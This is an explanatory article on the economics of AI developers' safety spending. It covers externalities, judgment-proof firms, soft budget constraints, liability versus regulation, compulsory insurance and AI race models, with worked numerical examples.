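# Incentives for AI developers when neglecting safety carries no market or regulatory penalty

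## Safety spending and the penalties that could back it

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If one of their systems fails badly, many of the people it hurts will not be the company's customers. Economic theory predicts that a company spends too little on preventing harm it does not have to pay for, and the size of the shortfall depends on who can make it pay.

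### What counts as safety spending

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a careful developer tests its systems during development, studies their likely social effects before release, and is prepared to delay a release or drop a project.

Safety spending falls into roughly five categories, including research, testing, safeguards and security. Research looks for ways to make models behave as intended and to notice when they don't. Testing means probing a model before release, for instance to learn whether it will help a user build a weapon or break into a network. Once the model is on sale, the developer runs and maintains safeguards such as monitoring systems and classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document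 a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its classifiers and monitors could go out of date, or fail because someone had circumvented or accidentally disabled them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Security protects the model and the company's data from theft. The potential thieves that concern Anthropic include foreign states and impostors who take jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

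The fifth cost is delay, which never appears in the accounts but can still be the largest. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If rivals keep to their schedules, an extra month of testing shortens the brief period in which a model earns most of its money. But a developer that skips the month and discovers a dangerous capability late may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", in the words of the S-1, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

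The safety tax, which machine-learning researchers often call the "alignment tax", is the performance, speed or money a developer gives up for safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on a self-driving car. Another example is the revenue a company forgoes by declining to build a facial recognition system. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* proposes comparing such different sacrifices by treating each as a slowdown. For example, a precaution might set a developer back as much as if all its staff and computers worked 20 percent slower.

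### Work that sells the product and work that protects outsiders

Much safety work makes a better product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that offer customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to someone asking about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay for a safer model, either by training it further on its own data or by having the supplier do so. In Tsoy's basic set-up, the supplier faces no liability or reputational loss when the chatbot makes errors. It still has a reason to invest, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the supplier can bargain for part of that gain in its fee. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors like this and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

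Other safety work does almost nothing for the buyer. The travel agency gets the same chatbot whether or not the supplier has spent a year making sure that the underlying model will not help a stranger design a pathogen. Smaller harms can also fall on people other than the buyer. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk posed by people awaiting trial. If it is biased, it harms the accused, who did not buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of research, gives the example of intimate images generated without the subject's consent, which cause the victim psychological and social harm.

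There is some evidence on where developers' attention goes. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them into nine approaches, and asked what incentive a company had to pursue each. Three areas stood out as neglected:

- "model organisms" of misalignment, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault
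- the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another
- safety by design, for instance systems that come with a formal proof of how they will behave

Arguably none of these does much for a paying customer this year. But a count of papers is a crude measure of spending, because companies do plenty of safety work they never publish. This count is also more than two years old.

A single item in a safety budget can serve both the developer and the public. Security against theft, for example, protects the developer's most valuable asset and protects the public from whoever would have stolen it.

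### How a penalty reaches the budget

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to a company's transactions. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles that might have had faulty brakes. The fault endangered the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no dealings with Volkswagen and so could not take their business elsewhere.

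A developer takes an externality into account only if someone can charge the developer for it. Its incentive then depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability that someone detects and punishes a failure multiplied by the size of the punishment. Suppose a failure does $10 billion of damage, and the developer estimates a one-in-four chance that a court will make it pay $4 billion. The expected penalty is $1 billion, a tenth of the harm. Five groups can impose such penalties.

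Customers can penalize a developer that neglects safety by paying less or leaving. They can do this quickly and without a lawyer, but they punish only the failures they notice and care about. Askell and colleagues observe that buyers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, or of a neural network, by looking at it. Buyers can wait to see which products fail, but that is a poor method if the first failure is irreversible.

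**Investors and lenders** can penalize a developer by selling their shares, withholding new money or charging more interest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. But lenders price the risk to their own money, which only partly overlaps with the risk to everyone else. If AI killed everybody, thezvi notes, the stock and the bond would perform identically. Financing can even work against safety by giving a developer a reason to release sooner. Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use, and NDTV Profit reports the company's warning that slow growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

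Insurers can charge a careless developer more, attach conditions to a policy, or refuse to write one. Premiums directly affect a developer's budget because they turn a remote loss into a regular bill. This requires an insurer that can take on the risk. According to a filing quoted by CBS News, Anthropic told investors that there might be no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate," with the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

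Courts can award damages after harm has happened. The claimant has to show who caused it, which is hard when the harm is something like a general loss of trust in online sources. A court also cannot collect more than the company owns, and Askell and colleagues note that a company whose losses are limited in this way may give too little weight to the largest accidents.

**Regulators** can fine a developer, block a release, or require particular precautions in advance. Acting in advance is an advantage when no later payment could make up for the damage. To do it well, regulators must know how risky a system is, and in 2019 Askell and colleagues thought that even the companies could barely measure this. They added that AI companies can generally move to another country easily.

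Some penalties fall on companies that did not cause the harm. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The developer responsible would then bear only part of the penalty, and developers that prevent their own incidents could still be penalized for a rival's. Pressure can also lead a company to choose the wrong safety measures. Redwood Research argues that a company acting to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most.

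All of this assumes that the developer has a hard budget, meaning it must cover its losses with its own money or fail. A developer with a soft budget expects a government or a partner to rescue it, so the threat of a fine or a lost customer is weaker.

### A numerical example

In this illustrative example, a hypothetical developer faces one possible failure, which would do $10 billion of damage. The probability of the failure is 10 percent if the developer spends nothing on prevention. Spending an amount s lowers it to 0.1 × exp(−s/k), where k is $100 million. Each further $100 million removes about 63 percent of the remaining probability, so it lowers the probability by less than the previous $100 million did.

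Call the share of the harm that the developer bears a. The developer chooses s to make the following sum as small as possible:

s + a × 0.1 × $10 billion × exp(−s/k)

The first term is the bill for safety and the second is the harm the developer expects to pay for. The sum is smallest where the last dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives

s = k ln(a × 0.1 × $10 billion / k)

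or zero where the formula would give a negative number.

| Share of harm borne | Safety spending | Probability of failure | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $230 million | 1% | $100 million |
| Half | $161 million | 2% | $200 million |
| A fifth | $69 million | 5% | $500 million |
| A tenth | Nothing | 10% | $1 billion |

In the bottom row, the developer bears a tenth of the harm and spends nothing on safety. The first dollar would prevent $10 of expected harm, which makes it well worth spending for society. But the developer would get back only $1 of that, so it would break even on the first dollar and lose money on the second. Spending nothing is therefore reasonable from the developer's point of view, even if it judges the risk correctly and has no ill will.

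The exact zero depends on the shape of the curve and the value of k. If the first few dollars were enormously effective, a developer would spend something at any share of the harm. If k were $200 million, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm would also spend nothing. Tsoy uses a different curve, on which the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety-training data, and notes that Gordon and Loeb proposed the same mathematical form in 2002 for the risk of security breaches. In such models, each further dollar brings a smaller return.

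The example leaves out customers who would pay extra for safety and rivals who might release first. The two usual positions on AI safety spending differ on how such customers and rivals affect the figure.

### Two starting positions

On one view, safety pays for itself because it sells. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED, as summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. A Fortune profile of the company has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Askell and colleagues set out the reasoning, which is ordinary product-safety economics. Customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones will pay less for the unsafe ones, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years will take damage to its reputation into account. The *International AI Safety Report*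 (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, allows that the loss of user trust after a risky release could give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest.

People who hold this view can also question the value of speed. A late entrant can learn from the front-runner's research and its experience of the market, and Askell and colleagues concede that in many industries these advantages may outweigh those of being first. They add that AI companies are run by people, who mostly prefer not to hurt anyone.

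The opposing view starts from competition and from harm that developers don't pay for. A developer that cuts safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues feared that the companies could all end up in much the same positions as before, with more dangerous products. The 2025 report similarly argues from the industry's structure that firms in fierce competition tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. That finding comes from theory and from other industries, and the report acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

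Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that "all this safety stuff" made things harder (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Yeni Şafak. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow its development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

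These remarks are weak evidence for either side, because they come from a company that markets itself on safety and because a share prospectus lists as many risks as its lawyers can identify. They are also compatible, since customers may pay extra for a model that does not embarrass them but not for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety, so a race need not end badly. They suggest the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They judged in 2019 that these pressures were weaker for AI companies.

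## Models of a developer that does not bear its losses

The share of a harm that a developer expects to pay for depends on how much it owns and whether it expects a rescue. Decades ago, economists worked out the first effect for defendants too poor to pay court damages and the second for loss-making firms in socialist economies. Their results fit into the formula for safety spending with little change.

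### Soft budget constraints

The Hungarian economist János Kornai calls a firm's budget soft when the firm can spend more than it earns because some other institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. In Kornai (1986), *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the help can be a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan on easy terms. A firm in this position responds less to prices, since someone else pays part of a higher bill for steel. It also responds less to fines and insurance premiums, for the same reason.

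Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, defines the softness of a budget by whether decision makers expect a rescue. Managers who count on one have a soft budget even if it never comes. Kornai expresses the degree of softness as the probability, from 0 to 1, that managers attach to a rescue. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, adds that the problem comes from repeated bailouts rather than single ones, because each bailout makes other firms more hopeful. But a firm can also expect help without any precedent, for instance because it has a monopoly on something indispensable or because its managers know the people who control the money.

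Kornai's own example is Hungarian hospitals. He and his colleagues followed 42 that were in serious financial trouble in mid-2002. None closed or merged until 2007, when five did. Two large state programmes had rescued 38 hospitals in 1996 and 30 in 2002, and 16 hospitals were in both. Kornai concludes that the hospitals counted on a bailout and overspent accordingly. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if those 16 hospitals had unusually expensive patients and too little funding.

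In their 2003 survey *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland examine why rescuers step in. A bank may hope to recover an earlier loan, a politician may want to save jobs, and a government may fear that one failure will bring down other firms. These motives are strongest once a firm is in trouble, so announcing in advance that there will be no rescue does little to harden its budget constraint. Changing who would have to pay helps more, for example by spreading credit among many lenders so that nobody can easily arrange a rescue.

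### Why a lender refinances a bad project

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show that a soft budget can arise without politics, because a bank interested only in profit can end up rescuing projects it should never have funded. In their model, a founder asks a bank for money. A good project finishes after one period, while a poor one takes two and needs a second instalment as large as the first. The founder knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has paid the first instalment.

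To put illustrative numbers on this, let each instalment be 1. A good project returns 1.4. A poor one returns nothing after the first period and 1.5 after the second. The founder of a poor project also gets something the bank can't take from her, such as perks or reputation, which is worth 0.3 to her if the project finishes. If the bank stops the project halfway, she ends up 0.1 worse off than if she had never begun. The outcome follows by working backwards:

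1. After one period, the bank has spent 1 on a poor project and cannot get it back. Paying another 1 brings in 1.5, so the bank gains 0.5 by paying.
2. The founder foresees this. She expects to finish and gain 0.3, so she applies for the money.
3. The bank foresees it as well, but cannot tell her from the founder of a good project. If three-quarters of applicants are good, the bank earns 0.4 on each of those and loses 0.5 on each of the rest. That is an average profit of 0.175, so it lends to everyone.

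The poor project costs 2 and yields only 1.8, even counting the founder's private gain, so it should not have been started. If her private gain were more than 0.5, the project would be worth doing overall. The bank would also prefer to commit to never paying the second instalment, because founders of poor projects would then not apply. But a contract to do this would have little effect, because both sides will want to renegotiate it once the first instalment is paid.

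Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to spread capital among lenders. Suppose the first bank has only 1 to lend and needs a second bank for the second instalment. The return of 1.5 depends partly on how closely the first bank has supervised the project. The second bank can't observe that supervision and wants a share of the return, so the first bank keeps only part of what its supervision produces and supervises less. If the expected return falls to 0.9, nobody will pay 1 to obtain it. The project stops, and a founder who foresees this doesn't apply. Spreading capital therefore imposes discipline by making the project less valuable. It changes which projects get funded only when refinancing is profitable for a single lender but unprofitable for two.

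A government is likely to be more willing than a bank to keep funding a failing project. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the contrast between one lender and several grows if the single lender cares about the benefit to everyone instead of its own profit. In the example, such a lender would pay the second instalment of 1 even if the project returned only 0.8, because the founder's gain of 0.3 brings the total benefit to 1.1.

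For an AI developer, the first instalment might pay for a data centre. Once the data centre exists, the partner that financed it can gain by investing more, even if the venture loses money overall. The same is true after an accident, as long as the chips still work and customers still want the product. The developer can then expect more funding regardless of how it used the first instalment.

In the model, hard budgets also have a drawback. Some excellent projects are slow, and dispersed lenders stop funding these along with the poor ones, so capable founders choose quick projects with modest returns. A year of safety testing makes a project slower, so the financial discipline that prevents waste could also discourage testing.

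### Assets smaller than the harm

Even a developer that expects no rescue can lose only what it owns. A party that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats an accident carrying $100,000 of liability the same as one carrying $30,000. In another example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk, and may spend too little on making it safe.

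Both mistakes appear in the example of the $10 billion failure. A developer with assets of $2 billion bears at most a fifth of the harm, so it spends about $69 million on safety instead of $230 million. The probability of failure is then 5 percent, and the developer expects to pay $100 million in damages. It will release any model that earns more than the $169 million total, although the expected cost to everyone, including victims who go unpaid, is $569 million. If its assets were $1 billion or less, it would spend nothing on safety. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, a party whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

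The legal rule can change this. Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell finds that negligence gives a sharper incentive, because a party that takes the required care escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only lowers its chance of paying. Suppose the law requires the efficient $230 million. In the example, the developer's spending is as follows:

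| Developer's assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $69 million | $69 million |
| $4 billion | $139 million | $230 million |
| $10 billion | $230 million | $230 million |

Safety spending jumps when the developer's assets reach about $3.7 billion, because complying then becomes cheaper than risking a lawsuit. But this result depends on the court knowing the right standard, which is hard in a young industry. If the court required only $100 million, a developer with $4 billion in assets would spend just that amount, which is less than it would spend under strict liability.

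Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't use up the assets available to victims, but spending on safety does. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, show that a potentially judgment-proof party may spend more on care than is efficient. This can happen because a company that goes bankrupt loses its remaining cash anyway, so part of what it spent on care comes out of the victims' compensation.

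The correction is small in the example. If the developer pays for safety out of its $2 billion, it spends about $71 million instead of $69 million, and the pattern in the table stays the same. The correction would be larger for a developer that thought failure was likely.

### Rescuing owners, creditors or victims

"Bailout" can mean several things, and they have different effects on safety. The largest effect comes from a rescue that leaves the owners with their stake. If r is the probability that the owners expect such a rescue after a failure, the share of harm borne becomes

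a = (assets ÷ harm) × (1 − r)

With assets of $2 billion and a 50 percent chance of rescue, the developer's share of the loss falls from a fifth to a tenth, and its safety spending falls from $69 million to zero. Economists call this moral hazard: taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A 50 percent chance that nobody can prove who caused the harm would have the same effect without any government payment, because the developer cares only about the probability that it will have to pay.

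Protecting creditors affects safety less directly. Suppose the government will repay the developer's lenders after a failure but let the owners lose everything. If the owners financed the whole $2 billion themselves, the promise changes nothing. If they borrowed half of it without a guarantee, lenders who could observe how safe the models were would charge a careless developer more, so the developer would take account of the lenders' $1 billion as well as its own. The guarantee removes the lenders' reason to check. The owners then have only their own $1 billion at risk, a tenth of the harm, and again spend nothing on safety. Secured debt can weaken the incentive in a similar way without any guarantee, if the lenders are repaid before accident victims.

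Government compensation for victims need not weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety. If the developer hands over its $2 billion and the government pays the other $8 billion, the developer loses as much as it would have if the government had paid nothing. The incentive weakens if public compensation replaces the developer's payment, or if victims who receive it don't sue. The government can avoid this by paying victims promptly and then pursuing the developer for whatever it owns.

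The government will find it harder to protect only the victims if hospitals or the army depend on the developer's systems. It then wants to keep the company running, and the quickest way may be to leave the owners in place. It could instead take over the company, keep the staff and computers working, and cancel the shares. That would preserve the penalty for owners, provided they expect it beforehand.

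### Secure companies and desperate ones

Financial security can also make a company more careful, because a company close to failure may have nothing left to lose. Suppose a developer has assets worth $1 billion and owes $1.5 billion at the end of the year. If it spends the year testing its new model, its assets will still be worth $1 billion, and all of that will go to its lenders. If it releases the model immediately, there is a 30 percent chance that the company will be worth $3 billion and a 70 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. Releasing lowers the company's expected value to $900 million, but it raises the owners' expected payoff from nothing to $450 million, because they keep $1.5 billion if the gamble succeeds. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". Harm to outsiders doesn't discourage the gamble, since the owners have no money left to pay for it.

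Outside support can stop the gamble. The owners will prefer to test if a partner offers them a stake worth $500 million on condition that they finish the testing. Unconditional money would be less reliable, because the owners might use it to gamble on a larger scale.

Future profits also encourage caution, because the developer loses them if a failure destroys the company. Suppose the developer with $2 billion in assets also expects $3 billion of future profits. It now has $5 billion to lose, equal to half the harm a failure would cause, and spends $161 million on safety. Even with a 50 percent chance of rescue, it spends $92 million, more than the $69 million spent by a developer with neither future profits nor a rescuer. Comparing companies that have backers with companies that don't could therefore be misleading about how backing affects safety spending.

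The effect of financial support on safety depends on what triggers it. Funding that carries a developer through a slow year gives it time to be careful, but a promise that it will survive an accident removes part of the penalty for causing one. Ideally, support would be generous but stop if the developer caused serious harm. Dewatripont and Maskin's argument suggests that a threat to stop would be hard to believe, because after the accident the supporter would face the same choice as the bank in their model and might well gain by continuing.

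### Liability or regulation

If damages cannot exceed a company's assets, the obvious alternative to liability is to require precautions in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when the company knows more than the regulator, because a company that expects to pay will use what it knows. Liability is also often cheaper to administer, since courts act only after an accident while regulators must check everyone. Inability to pay and a low chance of a lawsuit favour regulation. Shavell concludes that direct constraints should play an important part in controlling activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

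The largest harms from frontier AI could exceed any company's assets, which is a reason to prefer regulation to liability, but developers know far more about their models than an agency does, which is a reason to prefer liability.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation works properly alone when regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying for harm, and that using both is generally better. In the numerical example, suppose a cautious regulator requires every developer to spend at least $150 million. The developer with $2 billion in assets raises its spending from $69 million to $150 million, and its probability of failure falls from 5 percent to about 2.2 percent. The minimum makes up for that developer's inability to pay full damages. A developer with $10 billion would spend $150 million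 under regulation alone but $230 million if it also faced liability, because liability gives it a reason to use its own knowledge.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts may be unable to collect damages after a catastrophe, but they can often collect after a smaller harm. In his 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when a developer's system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to a much larger one. These damages would be based on the larger risk, so the developer would pay for that risk while it still has the money.

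Suppose that, at every level of safety spending, a minor incident from the same cause is five times as likely as the $10 billion failure, and that only one of the two will happen. The developer has $2 billion, so a court could not collect $8 billion of the damage from the larger failure. Punitive damages of $1.6 billion for the minor incident make up for that shortfall, because the developer is five times as likely to pay them as to cause the larger failure. It now expects to bear the whole harm, so it spends the efficient $230 million.

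If minor incidents are only twice as likely as the catastrophe, the necessary award rises to $4 billion, which the developer doesn't have. It can lose at most $2 billion either way, and it spends about $179 million, still far more than $69 million. But the proposal has no effect if the catastrophe comes without any warning.

Minor incidents and catastrophes may also have different causes, so a developer could learn to prevent embarrassing small failures while leaving the larger danger in place. It would have a strong reason to hide any near miss that outsiders hadn't noticed. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor incident did $20 million of damage, an award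 of $1.6 billion would be 80 times the compensation.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make the full $10 billion available, but a judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy it. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of liability, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. Similarly, if the developer with $2 billion bought full cover at a fair price, its safety spending and premium would total $330 million, compared with $169 million for safety spending and expected damages if it went uninsured. Proposals therefore usually make insurance compulsory.

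*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is and to dilute them when they can't. In the example, an insurer that can observe safety spending charges the expected harm at each level of spending, and the developer chooses to spend $230 million. If the insurer can't observe spending, the premium doesn't depend on it, so a fully insured developer spends nothing, which is less than it would spend without insurance. An insurer that understands this charges $1 billion. A deductible of $2 billion, which the developer would have to pay itself, would restore the incentive to spend about $69 million.

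Shavell's 1986 paper notes that insurers can check more easily whether a company has installed a safety device than how well it trains its plant operators. An AI insurer could probably verify that a developer runs a classifier on every request. The insurer would have more difficulty finding out whether the testers looked hard for dangerous behaviour or stopped at the release date.

Cristian Trout argues for compulsory insurance in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), using nuclear power as a precedent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to carry private insurance, had the government cover further damage, and capped total liability. Congress later replaced much of the government's coverage with a pool that all reactor operators must pay into after a serious accident. Trout proposes that frontier AI developers likewise be required to carry insurance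 and face strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents, with nobody else in the supply chain liable. He expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation.

The cap and the pool make it easier to find insurers, but both reduce what a developer pays for an accident it causes. With a cap of $5 billion, a developer whose premium reflected its safety spending would spend $161 million on safety instead of $230 million. If five developers shared a $10 billion bill equally, each would pay a fifth of the bill for an accident it caused and, if the others did not monitor it, would spend $69 million on safety. The other four would have good reason to monitor it closely. The pool therefore works well only if its members can inspect each other and act on what they find, which is awkward for competitors with secrets to protect.

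A simpler rule is to require a minimum level of assets. In the example, a developer that must hold at least $5 billion has enough at stake to spend $161 million. Shavell acknowledges that such rules may keep out parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. Among AI developers, the rule would favour the largest companies.

### Testing combined with liability

In their 2023 paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles study AI systems whose harmful effects are uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough by itself. When testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm.

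A separate example shows why the combination can work. A developer with $2 billion in assets can earn $500 million by releasing a model. The model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, releasing it will cause $10 billion in damage. A test that always reveals the danger costs $200 million, mostly from delay.

With liability but no testing rule, the developer expects that releasing without a test will lead to $200 million in damages, a tenth of its assets, and leave it with a net gain of $300 million. Testing first and withholding a dangerous model would bring it only $250 million on average. It therefore skips the test, and the expected harm to everyone is $1 billion.

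If the law requires testing but imposes no liability, the developer learns that the model is dangerous and releases it anyway. If the law also makes the developer liable, a developer that finds a danger withholds the model, because releasing it would gain $500 million but would certainly lose the developer its $2 billion in assets. The test doesn't increase the assets the developer can lose, but finding the danger raises the chance of losing them from one in ten to a certainty.

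The arrangement fails if the developer could earn enough from a release. A developer that could earn $3 billion and lose only $2 billion would release a model it knew to be dangerous. The arrangement also fails if the test is poor. A test that misses half of the dangerous models leaves $500 million of expected harm, and a developer whose model has passed will have little reason to hold it back. For the most dangerous systems, a regulator would still need the power to block a release.

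Taxes are another way to charge for harm, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that they fall short when beliefs about the risk differ. To see how this can happen, suppose the developer in the earlier numerical example can pay for the whole $10 billion and faces a tax equal to any damage it does. If it believes that the probability of failure without precautions is 2 percent when it is really 10 percent, it spends $69 million on safety, the same amount as a developer that knows the true probability but has only $2 billion in assets.

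A regulator could instead collect the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the risk and on how much the developer has spent on safety. The developer's optimism would then matter less, and so would its inability to pay later. But the regulator would have to know how much each precaution lowers the risk. If it underestimated the risk by the same factor as the developer, the developer would again spend $69 million. Mandatory tests can help by giving the regulator and the developer the same evidence, though the two may still disagree about what a test result implies for a failure that has never happened.

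## Models of competition, customers and safety rules

How much a developer spends on safety also depends on whether rivals might release first and whether customers might switch to a competitor. Economists have mostly modelled these two pressures separately. Competition usually lowers safety in models where companies race to be first, and often raises it in models where they compete for customers who notice accidents.

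### Racing to be first

The best-known race model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

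Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The runner-up holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level (or 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

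If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, each team chooses 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five, so extra competitors make a disaster more likely.

Information also makes disaster more likely. Two teams that know neither team's capability face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they can see both capabilities, the lead averages one-third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 percent. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* doubts that learning about one's own progress would have this effect, because a company's leaders might become much more careful once they believed their work was dangerous. The model excludes this possibility because it fixes the relation between safety and disaster and assumes that everyone already knows it.

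*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers that promise to give away much of any extraordinary profit. The promise narrows the gap in payoff between winning and losing the race, which weakens the incentive to cut back on safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on the temptation to neglect safety in order to catch up. Players who fell behind in its simplified race turned to unsafe development, but they risked far less than a company does and had no engineers or customers who might object.

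### More companies and fewer resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a "doom" that harms everyone. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

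A much simpler model than theirs shows one reason for this. Suppose a company that puts a share x of its resources into speed wins with a probability equal to its part of the industry's total speed, and that its AGI causes doom with probability x. A safe win is worth V to the winner, and doom costs every company D. Each of n identical companies then chooses the x that satisfies

x / (1 − x) = ((n − 1) / n) × V / (V + D)

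If V and D are equal, two companies each put 20 percent of their resources into speed, three put in 25 percent and ten put in 31 percent. A company that becomes 1 percent faster improves its chance of winning by about 0.5 percent if it has one rival and by about 0.9 percent if it has nine, because nine rivals together hold a larger share of the total chance of winning. Adding rivals doesn't increase the reward for safety in the same way.

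In the full model, when the market is larger than a critical size, AGI has a negative expected value for the companies, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that doom would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to race. A safe win is worth $100 billion, and doom would cost each company the $100 billion it owns. The probability of doom is 55 percent if one company races and 60 percent if both do. A company that stays out while its rival races expects to lose $55 billion. If it joins in, it has an even chance of winning in the 40 percent of cases that end safely, which is worth $20 billion. Subtracting the expected $60 billion loss from doom leaves an expected loss of $40 billion, so it chooses to race.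 Both companies would prefer that nobody raced, and each would stay out if it were sure the other would too, because a company racing alone expects to lose $10 billion.

David Tan, in *The Suicide Region* (2025), concludes that such a race stops only if companies bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability this would take. In his example, a charge of more than $15 billion for entering the race would keep a company out. A threat to collect the money after ruin would not, because the company could no longer be made to pay.

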